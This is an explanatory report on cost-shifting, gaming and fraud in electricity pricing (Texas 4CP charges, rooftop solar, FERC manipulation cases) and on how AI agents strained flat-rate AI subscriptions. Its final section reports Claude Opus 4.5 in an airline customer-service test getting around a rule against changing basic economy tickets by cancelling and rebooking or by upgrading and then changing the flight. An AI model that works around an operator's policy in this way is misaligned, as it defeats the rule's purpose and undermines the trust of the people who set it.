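| Start | 100 | $60,000 | 10 |
| Round 1 | 90 | $66,667 | 5 |
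| Round 2 | 85 | $70,588 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 83 | $72,289 | none |

The loop stops after the third round because no remaining customer can shut down for less than the new charge of $72,289. The 83 who still pay are charged 20% more than at the start, an increase of $1.02 million in total. The 17 who avoid the charge gain less than that because they lose production when they shut down. If the first ten lose $20,000 each, the next five $63,000 and the last two $69,000, their losses total about $650,000. The network still costs $6 million, so the customers as a group are worse off by that amount.

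In general, let *F*(*r*) be the share of demand that can avoid the charge for less than the rate *r*, and *r*₀ the rate if nobody avoids it. The loop stops at a rate where

*r* × (1 − *F*(*r*)) = *r*₀

Each round of increases is smaller than the last as long as a 1% rise in the rate drives away less than 1% of the demand still being charged. In the first round, an 11% rise drove away less than 6%. If a 1% rise drives away more than 1%, the rate keeps climbing until only customers who can't leave remain.

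Schittekatte, Momber and Meeus (2018), in *Future-Proof Tariff Design*, build this loop into a model of households that can buy solar panels and batteries. Active households invest whenever it lowers their bills, while passive ones never do. The model solves for a tariff that recovers the network's fixed cost and at which no active household would gain by buying more or less equipment. Active households buy more batteries when batteries are cheaper. Many regulators have considered replacing charges per kilowatt-hour with a charge on each home's highest demand. In the model, when batteries are cheap, that charge leads active households to buy batteries that don't reduce the network's costs, and passive households pay higher bills as a result.

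In Texas, the loop has been weak so far. The transmission rate rose from $30.95 per kilowatt in 2013 to $68.55 in 2025, mostly because of new lines and inflation. Avoidance explains only about 4% of the rate. The number of large customers responding to 4CP rose from 418 in 2022 to 1,080 in 2024, according to ERCOT figures cited by NRG, but some of the new responders are bitcoin mines that came to Texas partly for cheap power.

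Most older industrial customers can't avoid the charge either. Only 20% to 30% of industrial customers actively respond to 4CP and energy prices, according to a 2025 filing to the commission by Coleman and colleagues, cited in *The Explosion of Transmission Costs in ERCOT* (Bennett and Piracci, 2026), a paper for a conservative think tank. Those that respond usually cut only part of their load. For the rest, a short shutdown is too expensive or physically impossible, so they pay the higher rate along with households. Better forecasting software will help customers whose main obstacle was having to watch the grid all summer, but not plants that can't stop safely. A large battery could help both groups avoid the charge.

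### Rooftop solar in California

California's argument over rooftop solar is mainly about how to separate avoided costs from shifted ones. Under the state's older rules, known as net metering, a home with solar panels paid for the electricity it took from the grid minus what it sent back, so each kilowatt-hour from the roof was worth roughly the full retail price. Suppose that price is 30 cents and the utility saves 8 cents by not supplying the power. The 8 cents is an avoided cost, and the other 22 cents, which would have gone towards wires, wildfire prevention and public programmes, shifts to other customers.

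In 2024, California's Public Advocates Office, which represents consumers at the state's utility regulator, estimated that rooftop solar would cost customers without it $8.5 billion that year. Richard McCann, a consultant working for the solar industry's trade association, revised the calculation and found that rooftop solar saved all customers a net $1.5 billion.

Two disagreements account for much of the $10 billion difference between the two estimates. McCann left out the electricity that solar homes use themselves, arguing that a utility has no right to revenue from power it never delivered. Utilities likewise don't bill households for the electricity an efficient fridge saves. McCann also credited rooftop solar with holding down California's peak demand since the mid-2000s, which would have saved the utilities from building lines and power stations.

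The first argument concerns fairness and may be a good one, but it doesn't change how much cost shifts to other customers. When a home stops buying 500 kWh a month, others must cover the fixed costs it used to pay, whether it installed solar panels or a more efficient fridge. If the second argument is correct, part of the shift is a real saving, but nobody can observe how much California would have built without the panels. Newer panels also save less than early ones did, because the grid is now tightest after sunset, when a panel without a battery supplies nothing.

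In April 2023, the state cut the payment new solar customers receive for exported power, bringing it closer to what that power saves the utility. Existing customers generally keep the old terms for 20 years after connecting, so much of the cost shift will continue well into the 2030s.

### Whether avoidance saves on future lines

The best defence of peak avoidance in Texas is that lower peaks mean fewer new lines, which is similar to McCann's second argument. If this is right, part of the $225 million is an avoided cost that takes a few years to appear. In a rate case, Abbott (2019) argued on behalf of the commission's staff, in *Cross-Rebuttal Testimony and Workpapers of William B. Abbott*, that 4CP was appropriate both for dividing transmission costs and for charging customers. But the staff's recent draft report recommends using more peaks.

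To justify the whole shift of $225 million a year, avoidance would need to have prevented roughly $1.8 billion of transmission construction since the rule began more than 20 years ago. This figure uses the ratio of construction spending to annual charges for the lines that bring wind power from the west of Texas. The state spent $6.9 billion on those lines, and Bennett and Piracci estimate that they added about $870 million to transmission charges in 2015, their first full year. Texas spent an average of $2.4 billion a year on transmission from 2022 to 2024, so the required saving is less than one year of recent construction.

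NRG argues that 4CP has saved nothing. In later comments, the company charts the state's annual transmission cost since the market opened and finds no evidence that 4CP restrained it, even though record numbers of customers responded. NRG sells power to many of the households that pay the shifted cost. It also helped fund a 2017 paper by the economists William Hogan and Susan Pope, which concluded that 4CP produces "only a reallocation of the costs to other customers".

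The chart is weak evidence that avoidance saved nothing. Annual transmission costs rose from $1.5 billion in 2010 to $5.1 billion in 2024, and an increase that large could easily hide a saving of $225 million. Bennett and Piracci attribute much of the rise to the western wind lines, which Texas would have built regardless of demand at the summer peaks. The inflation-adjusted cost per unit of electricity has been roughly flat since 2015, but that doesn't prove that avoidance saved money either, since nobody knows what the cost would have been without it.

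NRG argues more convincingly that engineers size lines for the highest demand in each utility's own area, whenever that comes. A lower statewide peak saves money only if it leads them to build less. The company lists the day of highest demand in four regions of Texas for each year from 2008 to 2024. The regional peak fell on the same day as the state's annual peak in only 16 of 68 cases, and 11 of those were in the north. Houston's matched once in 17 years. Six regional peaks, all since 2018, came in winter, when 4CP gives no reason to cut demand.

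The overlap is probably somewhat greater than NRG's table suggests, because the table compares only the annual peak, while the charge depends on four monthly peaks. Customers also shut down on many hot afternoons that turn out not to count toward the charge, and some of those must have been regional peaks. Still, a planner in Houston can't rely on a bitcoin mine in West Texas switching off on the right day. Avoidance may have made some new lines unnecessary, but probably not enough to offset most of the costs shifted to other customers.

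Flexible demand can cancel the benefit of a new transmission line. Brenner, Roald and Amin (2025), in *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting*, model a company that can move its computing between two zones. When the company moves half its work out of zone A, that zone no longer needs its most expensive power station, and the price of all the power the company still uses there drops from $60 to $25 per megawatt-hour. But the work it moved now runs on power costing $70 in zone B, and the total cost of generation rises from $57,000 to $59,000. A 100 MW line between the zones should save $1,000, but the company moves even more of its work and the total stays at $59,000. The line starts to lower the total only at about 107 MW, when it is big enough to make the strategy unprofitable.

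This is a simple model in which the company knows everything about the market and uses a fifth of all the power. It also concerns moving demand between places, while 4CP rewards moving it between hours. Still, it undermines the general assumption that flexible customers reduce the need for lines, because their effect depends on which price they respond to.

The defence is weakest for the lines Texas now plans to build. NRG puts the cost of the largest planned projects at $31 billion to $33 billion and expects them to push the annual total above $10 billion. If peak demand stayed the same, the reward for avoiding a kilowatt would rise from $67 to about $120, and a 4% shift would amount to about $400 million a year. Bennett and Piracci expect current plans to add at least $100 a year to the average household's bill, while NRG's *ERCOT Transmission Costs and Rate Design* (2025) puts the increase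 at more than $200. Many of the new lines will mainly serve data centres and oil and gas sites that run day and night. Under 4CP, a data centre that switches to its own generators for a few summer afternoons could avoid paying for a line that Texas built to supply it.

The commission's July 2026 proposal would make such customers pay for their own connections and pay a minimum bill for at least 20 years. Serving a large data centre can also require strengthening lines far from its site. Masum (2026) reports in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that the proposal leaves open whether the data centre would pay for that work directly. The commission has asked for comments on the question. If it decides against direct payment, all customers will share the cost.

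## Telling legitimate response from gaming and fraud

Texas lets bitcoin mines avoid its transmission charge by shutting down when electricity demand peaks, while the Rumford paper mill had to pay a penalty over demand reductions it never made. Other customers bore the cost in both cases, so shifting costs to others does not by itself prove wrongdoing.

### Four terms

A price rule often measures something slightly different from what its designer wants. Texas records a mine's demand in four quarter-hours, but the aim is to divide the network's cost fairly and perhaps to reduce the need for new lines. The definitions of legitimate response, gaming and fraud depend on whether the recorded number and the intended result change together.

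- Responding to a price is changing what one uses or produces because of the price, in a way that brings about the result the designer wanted.
- Avoiding a charge is changing one's real, metered behaviour so as to owe less, whether or not the cost behind the charge falls.
- Gaming is earning a payment or avoiding a charge within the letter of a rule without providing what the rule was meant to buy.
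- Fraud is gaining money by deceiving someone, knowingly or recklessly, about a fact that affects the payment.

Avoiding a charge is a legitimate response when it also reduces strain on the network, as when a factory moves its work to the night. It is gaming when it lowers only the customer's bill. A lot of real avoidance falls somewhere between the two.

### Four tests

The delivery test is whether the conduct provides what the payment was for. The everyone test is whether the rule would still work if all its users did the same. The other two tests are whether the rule's designer foresaw the conduct and whether the conduct deceived anyone.

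| | Delivers? | Works if everyone does it? | Foreseen? | Deceives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that shuts through the peak hours | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Mine that shuts for four quarter-hours a year | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Stadium that turns on its lights to raise a baseline | No | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Seller of reductions that never happened | No | No | Yes, and forbidden | Yes |

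Suppose the factory stops from four to eight on every summer weekday. Engineers can rely on that when they size a line. If every factory did it, the network could be smaller, although the rate per kilowatt would rise.

The mine in the table has a perfect forecast and stops only for the 60 minutes that count, whereas real mines stop for much longer to be safe. Its demand really is zero at each reading, but the line has to carry its full load 15 minutes later. If everyone did the same, the peak would move to a neighbouring interval. 4CP's designers expected large customers to cut back at the peaks, but they wrote the rule before bitcoin existed.

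At the stadium, every meter reading was accurate. If there was deception, it was in letting PJM treat two hours of floodlights as ordinary use. A seller of imaginary reductions, by contrast, delivers nothing, and if every seller did this, the grid operator would get no help in an emergency. Designers require contracts and tests because they foresee this kind of lie, but foreseeing it doesn't mean they permit it.

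The everyone test is better for finding rules that need repair than for assigning blame. Ten car owners who all start charging at 10 pm fail it, although they are doing what the tariff encourages. The delivery test can also flag innocent people, such as a family that earns a reward because it was away on holiday. It works only if people agree on what the payment was for, and they don't agree on the purpose of 4CP. The mine has done part of what Texas wanted if the charge exists to lower the peak, but it has gamed the charge if the only purpose is to divide the cost of lines that the mine uses all year.

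### Whether using a gap is fair

One view is that a tariff is an offer, and that anyone may accept it on its terms. The argument has four premises:

1. A tariff sets out its conditions and prices in advance, for anyone who meets them.
2. Customers can read the conditions but not the designer's mind, and many rules have more than one purpose.
3. The designer wrote the rule and can amend it, so the designer is in the best position to close a gap.
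4. Punishing a customer who kept to the conditions amounts to changing them afterwards.

On this view the customer has acted fairly, and any loss is the designer's fault. Richard Silkman defended the Rumford baseline on similar grounds.

The opposing view is that conduct which defeats a rule's purpose is wrong even when the wording allows it:

1. The money comes from other customers, who are paying to get something in return.
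2. No designer can list every way of satisfying the words while providing nothing.
3. The purpose is often obvious to the person using the gap. Nobody at the ballpark can have thought that PJM wanted the floodlights on.
4. A person who accepts a payment knowing that it buys nothing is taking other people's money, whatever the rule says.

The two sides disagree mainly about how clear a rule's purpose has to be before a customer must respect it. The first view is stronger for peak charges, because regulators themselves disagree about the purpose and a mine's manager can hardly be expected to settle the question. It is much weaker for inflated baselines, because everyone involved knew that the programme was paying for a reduction in demand and was unsure only whether the operator would notice that it wasn't getting one.

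Automation weakens the case for holding either the rule's designer or the program's owner responsible when a program exploits a gap in a price rule. A designer who reviews the rule once a year is poorly placed to close a gap that a program finds in its first week. The program may also use the gap without its owner knowing, in which case the owner did not intend to ignore the rule's purpose.

### The anti-manipulation rule

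United States law takes the second view for wholesale electricity, with conditions. Congress banned manipulation of these markets in 2005, in section 222 of the Federal Power Act, and FERC put the ban into effect the next year through a regulation known as 18 CFR 1c.2. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) sets out the three things the agency has to establish:

1. Someone used a fraudulent scheme, made a false or misleading statement about something important, or did something that operated as a fraud.
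2. They acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Lawyers call this requirement scienter.
3. They did it in connection with a sale or transmission of electricity that FERC regulates.

FERC defines fraud more broadly than people usually do. Its definition includes any action taken "for the purpose of impairing, obstructing, or defeating a well-functioning market", and a market functions well only if its rules work. Repeating its 2013 order against Lincoln Paper, the other Maine mill accused of inflating its baseline, FERC said a company "need not violate a tariff, rule or regulation to commit fraud". Trading openly is not a defence if the purpose was to manipulate.

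Someone can therefore break the anti-manipulation rule while following every other rule, but only if they act intentionally or recklessly. A customer who unknowingly profits from a gap in the rules has not broken the anti-manipulation rule. It also doesn't apply to the Texas mines, because the state regulates most of ERCOT's market itself.

### JPMorgan's bids

The largest early test of this approach was a case about make-whole payments. When a grid operator schedules a power station and the market price does not cover the cost of starting it up and running it at its minimum level, the operator pays the difference. Without these payments, owners might refuse to start plants the grid needs.

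A JPMorgan trading subsidiary controlled the output of several power stations that were usually too expensive to run at a profit. FERC's investigators identified 12 bidding strategies that the subsidiary used in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. In some of them, it offered power for the next day at a very low or negative price so that the grid operator's scheduling software would pick the plant, and then collected make-whole payments. California's rules at the time let owners register costs of up to twice the official estimate.

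Suppose a plant costs $50,000 a day to start and run, and its power sells for $40,000. It should stay off, because running it would lose $10,000. But if the owner has registered the cost as $100,000 and bids low enough to be scheduled, the operator pays the owner $60,000 on top of the $40,000 from the market, and the owner makes a $50,000 profit.

In July 2013 JPMorgan's subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and $125 million in repayments, $410 million in total. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. Under the order approving the settlement, a trader can commit fraud even while following the tariff. In the passage FERC later quoted, fraud is determined by all the circumstances, "not by a mechanical rule limiting manipulation to tariff violations".

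JPMorgan's conduct fails the delivery test because the payments were meant to protect owners of plants the grid needed, and its bids made unneeded plants look cheap. It is harder to say whether the company deceived anyone. The bids were real offers, and the company supplied the power. But the bids misrepresented which plants were economical to run, and they did so to a scheduling program that used each bid as submitted.

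### Customers who never knew they had signed up

Two later cases, both in the market run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), involved much plainer deception. MISO covers much of the central United States and pays large customers to stand ready to cut their electricity use in an emergency. Companies can sign customers up, offer their combined reductions in a yearly auction and share the income with them. Because MISO pays for availability, a seller can collect the money for years without anyone learning whether the reductions exist.

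Philip Mango had worked in the industry since 2006. In January 2018, employees of another company told him over lunch that their chief executive had written a bot to collect customer data from the website of Ameren, an Illinois utility. The bot entered random account numbers until it found real ones. The company then enrolled those customers and kept all the money. Mango and a programmer friend built their own version over about a year. They ran the business through Ketchup Caddy, a company Mango had set up to sell a car accessory.

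MISO accepted a "mock test" in place of a real demonstration. The programmer searched the scraped data for hours in which a customer's use had happened to fall, and graphed the drop. On that evidence, Ketchup Caddy sold 211 MW of reductions in 2019, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021. Mango admitted that he had never contacted any of the customers before enrolling them in 2019 and that he knew they would not respond in an emergency.

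MISO's market monitor reran the three auctions without the false offers and found that prices would have been higher. Other suppliers had lost $17.6 million, while the two partners made about $1 million. In December 2024 FERC ordered Ketchup Caddy to pay a $25 million penalty and Mango to pay $1.5 million and return $506,502. Neither had answered the charges, so FERC treated the alleged facts as admitted. The programmer had settled two years earlier and returned his share. FERC's list of penalties, which includes a case from November 2026, still shows the Ketchup Caddy penalties as pending.

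The Voltus case, which ended in a settlement in January 2025, is less simple because the company also had real customers. Voltus started selling reductions to MISO in 2017, after a MISO employee confirmed that it would not have to show proof of its contracts when registering customers. According to the facts agreed with FERC, Voltus registered some customers who had not signed up, including some who had said they couldn't cut their use at all, and registered others for larger cuts than they had promised. It also enrolled one plant for another year months after the plant had closed for good.

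Voltus was already registering customers without contracts before it automated the work. At first it copied account numbers from utility bills that potential customers sent in, which limited how many it could register. In the summer of 2017 its chief executive, Gregg Dixon, and an employee developed a program called Scranta, which tried tens of millions of possible account numbers on Ameren's website. The company had registered about 41 MW from customers without contracts before Scranta, and it registered 207 MW for the next year and 216 MW for the year after.

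Voltus argued in its defence that it expected to find real customers before the reductions were due, and that other firms in the industry did the same. It did replace 22% of the uncontracted or overstated megawatts in 2018–19 and 46% in 2019–20. It would also have owed MISO penalties if it had failed to deliver in an emergency. But its staff discussed how to list the uncontracted customers so that MISO would never call on them.

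People at Voltus disagreed about the rules along much the same lines as the two views above. A contractor who managed the company's registrations didn't think the rules explicitly barred it from substituting a few customers later, but he believed Dixon's plan went against their "spirit". He left in the spring of 2017. Two years later, Dixon compared the company's work in MISO to cutting a bike trail at night on conservation land without clear permission, and asked colleagues whether they were comfortable with it. One replied that if they had waited for perfect rules, MISO would have had no demand response at all.

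Voltus agreed to repay $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty. Dixon agreed to pay $1 million and leave the board. Neither admitted nor denied the violations. FERC's enforcement staff accused Dixon of manipulation. They accused Voltus only of breaking MISO's tariff by selling reductions it had no contractual right to sell. In October 2021, MISO began requiring companies to upload the signature pages of their contracts.

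### American Efficient

The American Efficient case is far larger and still in dispute. PJM and MISO used to let companies sell energy efficiency in their capacity auctions, on the reasoning that a house with more efficient light bulbs needs less generation. American Efficient bought sales data on efficient products from manufacturers and large shops, calculated how much electricity the products would save and sold those savings to the grid operators. According to INDY Week (2026), it paid the shops as little as 12 cents per refrigerator and even less per light bulb.

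The bulbs existed and presumably used less power than the old ones. The dispute is partly about what would have happened without the payments, as it is in setting a baseline. If shoppers would have bought the same bulbs anyway, the grid operators paid hundreds of millions of dollars and got nothing extra. PJM alone paid about $466 million for capacity over more than ten years, plus a $27 million bonus for supposedly exceeding the commitment during a winter storm in 2022, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

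In April 2026 FERC found that American Efficient had broken both operators' tariffs by selling reductions it had no right to control, and had also manipulated the markets. It said the company had concealed how small its payments to shops were and had failed to tell PJM that two other grid operators had expelled it. FERC fined the company $722 million and ordered it to return about $410 million plus interest.

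American Efficient denies wrongdoing and argues that its contracts with shops and manufacturers gave it the right to sell the savings. It also argues that grid operators repeatedly approved its plans, and that FERC is using a fraud case to settle a policy dispute (Camacho, 2026, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*). This tariff-as-offer view has some support outside the company. e-mc2.gr's *Feds Fine Durham-Based Energy Efficiency Company $722 Million* reports the doubts of the energy lawyer Ari Peskoe, who noted that the contract with PJM did not require a proven connection to the household and wrote that "conduct that looks bad" can still be legal.

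Approval is a good defence only if the operators knew what they were approving. If American Efficient told PJM plainly that it was buying sales data for pennies, PJM was paying out under a bad rule it had written itself. If American Efficient hid this, as FERC found, the approvals are a much weaker defence. A former policy director of an affiliated company testified that American Efficient did not believe it was causing any efficiency, though the company called her a disgruntled employee.

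If a company doesn't pay a FERC penalty within 60 days, FERC has to sue in federal court, which considers the facts and the law afresh. American Efficient also claimed that the process denied it a jury trial, but a federal judge in North Carolina rejected that argument in December 2025 because the later lawsuit would provide one. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 18 July 2026. The next month, PJM asked the bankruptcy court to replace the company's management with a trustee, according to Stretto's *American Efficient* (2026). FERC's November list also shows the company's penalty as pending. PJM no longer accepts energy efficiency in its capacity auctions, a change that FERC approved in 2024 and a federal appeals court upheld.

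### When a program finds the strategy

In all these cases a person chose the strategy. Suppose instead that a company manages batteries in 10,000 homes, sells the homes' reductions in demand in a wholesale market and sets its program to earn as much as possible. The program learns to charge the batteries on evenings that count towards the baseline. Nobody suggested this or has noticed it. Every meter reading is accurate, and no rule restricts when a battery may charge.

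A manipulation case can proceed without a tariff violation, but it requires a guilty state of mind. A tariff case like the one against Voltus requires a violation, and the provisions involved don't mention state of mind. The program's discovery doesn't fit either kind of case.

| | Tariff broken | Tariff followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knew or was reckless | Tariff violation and manipulation | Manipulation |
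| Nobody knew or was reckless | Tariff violation | No violation |

A company has intentions only through its people. FERC found that Ketchup Caddy had the required intent because it was "acting through Mango", but the battery company has no such person whose intent could be attributed to it. The battery company may also be able to keep the money, because American courts treat an approved tariff as law that fixes what each side owes the other. The operator could change the formula for the future but would have no obvious way to recover what it had already paid.

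If an analyst sees that the batteries charge heavily on ordinary evenings and stop during events, and the manager leaves the program running, the company is then acting knowingly. The same is true if the manager leaves it running after the grid operator sends a letter about the pattern.

A company that doesn't know how its program makes money may still be reckless. The anti-manipulation rule follows a similar rule for financial markets, where courts have described recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, in the face of a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. Baseline inflation is a well-known problem, so a company might meet that standard if it gave its program the payment formula, told it to maximise income and never looked at how it did so. A company that made reasonable checks but missed the inflation probably would not. Because the rule requires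 at least recklessness, companies have some reason not to look too closely at a profitable program. That reason is weaker the more readily courts treat a failure to look as reckless.

Intent is also hard to prove. People rarely confess to fraud, so FERC infers intent from "common knowledge of the motives and intentions of [people] in like circumstances". It is easy to guess why staff switch on floodlights at an empty ballpark. But if a program charges a battery at six in the evening, that is evidence of what the payment formula rewards and much weaker evidence of what the program's owner wanted.

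The instructions people gave the program can be better evidence. In 2015, a jury in Chicago convicted the commodities trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Software had placed the orders, but its programmer testified about what Coscia had asked him to build. Similar evidence would be harder to find against an owner who asked only for the highest income, since that is a lawful goal.

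Two Californian cases suggest that intent can greatly affect the penalty for breaking a tariff. In 2024, seven NextEra subsidiaries with solar farms and batteries admitted breaking the rules for services that help keep the grid stable. They repaid $381,724 and, according to FERC, paid a penalty of $105,000, about a quarter of the repayment. Terra-Gen, which owns wind farms with batteries, settled a case about similar services in April 2026. FERC had investigated whether it deliberately disconnected its equipment from the operator's automatic control to avoid providing the services. Terra-Gen repaid $681,007 and paid a penalty of $4.95 million, more than seven times the repayment. It admitted breaking the tariff but neither admitted nor denied manipulation. Part of the difference may reflect its admitted failure to disclose the conduct in a compliance report, but the law firm McGuireWoods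 (2026) also sees the settlement as a sign that FERC's staff treat allegedly deliberate conduct as more serious.

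## What AI agents have done with prices and policies written for people

In the cases that FERC pursued, people devised the strategy, even when software carried out much of it. An AI agent, meaning a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, could find a strategy by itself, and in tests some agents have. But the clearest effect of agents on real prices so far came from people using them to consume far more of AI companies' flat-rate services than the companies had planned for, which did not require the agents to discover a strategy.

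### Why a flat price works until agents arrive

A flat monthly price suits a service that most customers use lightly. *Anthropic OpenClaw billing raises AI cost questions* compares AI subscriptions to gym memberships, which also depend on customers who use less than they could. Chatbot subscribers had to think of each question, type it and read the answer, and this limited their use, much as effort limited people's responses to electricity prices. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent working alone can generate thousands of requests.

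Let *h* be the share of subscribers who run agents round the clock, *H* what each of them costs the company per month, and *L* what an ordinary subscriber costs. Then

average cost = (1 − *h*) × *L* + *h* × *H*

Suppose an ordinary subscriber to a $200 plan costs the company $100 a month and a round-the-clock user costs $3,000. The table shows the result for 1,000 subscribers.

| | 1% run agents nonstop | 10% run agents nonstop |
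|---|---|---|
| Income | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of ordinary subscribers | $99,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost of round-the-clock users | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| Result | $71,000 surplus | $190,000 loss |

The plan breaks even when about 3.4% of subscribers run agents nonstop. At 10%, the company would have to charge $390 to cover its costs, and subscribers whose use costs it only $100 would have little reason to pay that. If they left, the average cost per subscriber would rise again, as the transmission rate rises when customers avoid the peaks.

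The $3,000 is an assumption, and published estimates vary enormously. *OpenClaw Is Dead*, by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, puts the cost of a personal agent at $25 to $50 a day at metered prices, or roughly $750 to $1,500 a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gives $1,000 to $5,000 for a single day of nonstop work. Both figures use the list price of the API, the metered service through which programs use a model, and the company's own cost is presumably lower. If 10% of subscribers run agents, the $200 plan loses money once each of those subscribers costs more than $1,100 a month. An agent in the Forrester analyst's range might or might not exceed that amount, while one in The Next Web's range would exceed it within about a day.

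### How Anthropic changed its plans

Anthropic sells subscriptions to its Claude models that cover both ordinary chat and Claude Code, its coding agent. In July 2025, it announced weekly limits starting in late August. In the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some people were running Claude Code continuously in the background, and one had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

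VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports that under the limits, most subscribers on the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, the cheaper of two models. A week has 168 hours, so one agent using Sonnet 4 could still run day and night. The limits mattered to people who ran several agents at once or used the more expensive Opus 4, which had an allowance of 24 to 40 hours a week.

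A weekly limit caps *H*. If a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs the company less than the price of the plan, the plan makes money even if everyone runs an agent. A company can also sell a more generous allowance and count on most people not using all of it, but then it depends on an estimate of how they behave.

The next change concerned OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. People use it to run an always-on agent that reads their messages, manages their calendar or writes code, and many had connected it to a Claude subscription. The Next Web cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running by early April 2026.

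On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan limits for OpenClaw and said it would extend this to all outside agent tools. Subscribers could keep using these tools if they paid separately for the extra use. In an email to customers, which one of them posted under the title *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic said that plans would still cover its own products, including Claude Code. To soften the change, it offered a one-time credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan (Anthropic, *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans*, 2026). The company's stated reason was that the outside tools "put an outsized strain on our systems" (TechRadar, *Bad news Claude users*, 2026).

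In May, Anthropic announced a compromise. From 15 June, outside tools would return to the plans but draw on a separate monthly credit. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that the credit would be $20 to $200 and that Anthropic would deduct usage from it at full API prices, whereas the ordinary plan limits were heavily subsidised. Many users objected, and Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start.

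According to the June notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". This is hard to reconcile with the April rule, and the notice doesn't mention OpenClaw by name. The same document records that on 7 October the company added monthly API credits to its larger plans, which pay for agents that run on a separate developer account. Agents that sign in with the plan itself still use the plan's limits.

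Flat prices have therefore survived, but with usage limits. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a $100 plan with five times the allowance of the basic paid plan. Limits apply over both five hours and a week, and there is a separate weekly limit for Fable, the company's most expensive model family. According to Anthropic's price list, this plan includes $100 of API credit a month, and the larger Ultra plan includes $200. Subscribers who reach a limit can continue at API prices, as Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains. On the basic plan, all use of Fable has been metered since 19 July, when a promotion described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) ended.

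The current terms also state the usage estimate behind the price. In Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, the advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage", and outside developers may not send requests through their users' plans. Electricity tariffs usually leave this kind of assumption unstated.

### What GitHub and OpenAI did

GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, did meter use of its coding assistant, Copilot, but it counted requests. By April 2026, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount, as GitHub (2026) explained when it announced the end of this system. Counting requests had been reasonable when each one produced a short answer. Once an agent could work for an afternoon on a single instruction, the number of requests indicated very little about the cost of serving them, and GitHub was paying much of the extra cost.

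GitHub announced the change on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). Since 1 June, it has charged for Copilot by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, at a different rate for each model. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits. Suggestions that complete a line as the programmer types still cost nothing extra, which makes sense because a person has to be typing to receive them. Customers who had paid for a year kept the old system until their plan ran out, but GitHub raised the number of requests that each use of a model counted as.

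OpenAI did the opposite, at least at first. In May, according to Axios, it offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent. *OpenClaw's Creator Joined OpenAI*, by the software company MindStudio, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paid ChatGPT plans would cover OpenClaw. Heavy use may still have been expensive to supply, since a company may accept losses for a while to win customers from a rival. Axios expected every provider to stop offering unlimited use eventually.

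### Cost control or favouring its own tools

Steinberger explained the April change differently, accusing Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product before moving to "lock out open source". He wasn't neutral, since he had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI. But Anthropic did exempt Claude Code, which can also run for hours. Drew reports in *Claude is Gaining on OpenClaw* that Anthropic's agents now offer many of the features that made OpenClaw popular.

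There is good evidence that cost and capacity mattered. The 2025 limits applied to Claude Code itself, months before OpenClaw existed. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits in May 2026, when it gained the use of a large SpaceX data centre, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

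Most likely, heavy use forced Anthropic to restrict something, and it chose a restriction that spared its own products. Capacity alone doesn't explain that choice, because a rule concerned only with cost would charge for the amount of computing, whichever program requested it. The April rule depended instead on who had made the program. The May plan came closer to separating people from automation, because the new credit also covered an Anthropic command for running Claude from a script. But the makers of the code editor Zed told their users that Claude Code would draw on the credit whenever they ran it inside Zed. For similar work, a programmer in another company's editor would have paid more than one in Anthropic's own.

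On either explanation, people chose to run these agents, and no agent found a loophole in a subscription. The subscribers used more of what they had bought, and it isn't clear that they were breaking a rule. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes how Anthropic's documentation had earlier banned subscription logins in outside tools, and how the company then said that nothing was changing. The episode shows that usage changed enough to make the subscription price unworkable.

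Metering quickly changed that usage in at least one case. The Forrester analyst switched the personal agent to a model about 20 times cheaper and kept the Claude subscription for serious coding. Most of the agent's work had never needed an expensive model, but the analyst had no reason to check while on a flat plan.

### A ticket the airline would not change

Some agents have found loopholes in tests. In part of τ²-bench, a test from the software company Sierra, an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and must follow a written policy while a simulated passenger makes requests. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy tickets, the cheapest kind, so the test's designers expected the agent to refuse.

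Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around a rule that passengers could not change a basic economy flight, according to the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with the model in November 2025. The simpler one was to cancel the ticket and book a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". The other relied on rules that let basic economy passengers change their cabin class and let passengers with a better ticket change their flights. The agent wrote in its reasoning, "This would be within policy!", and upgraded the passenger, changed the flight and in some cases moved the passenger back down afterwards.

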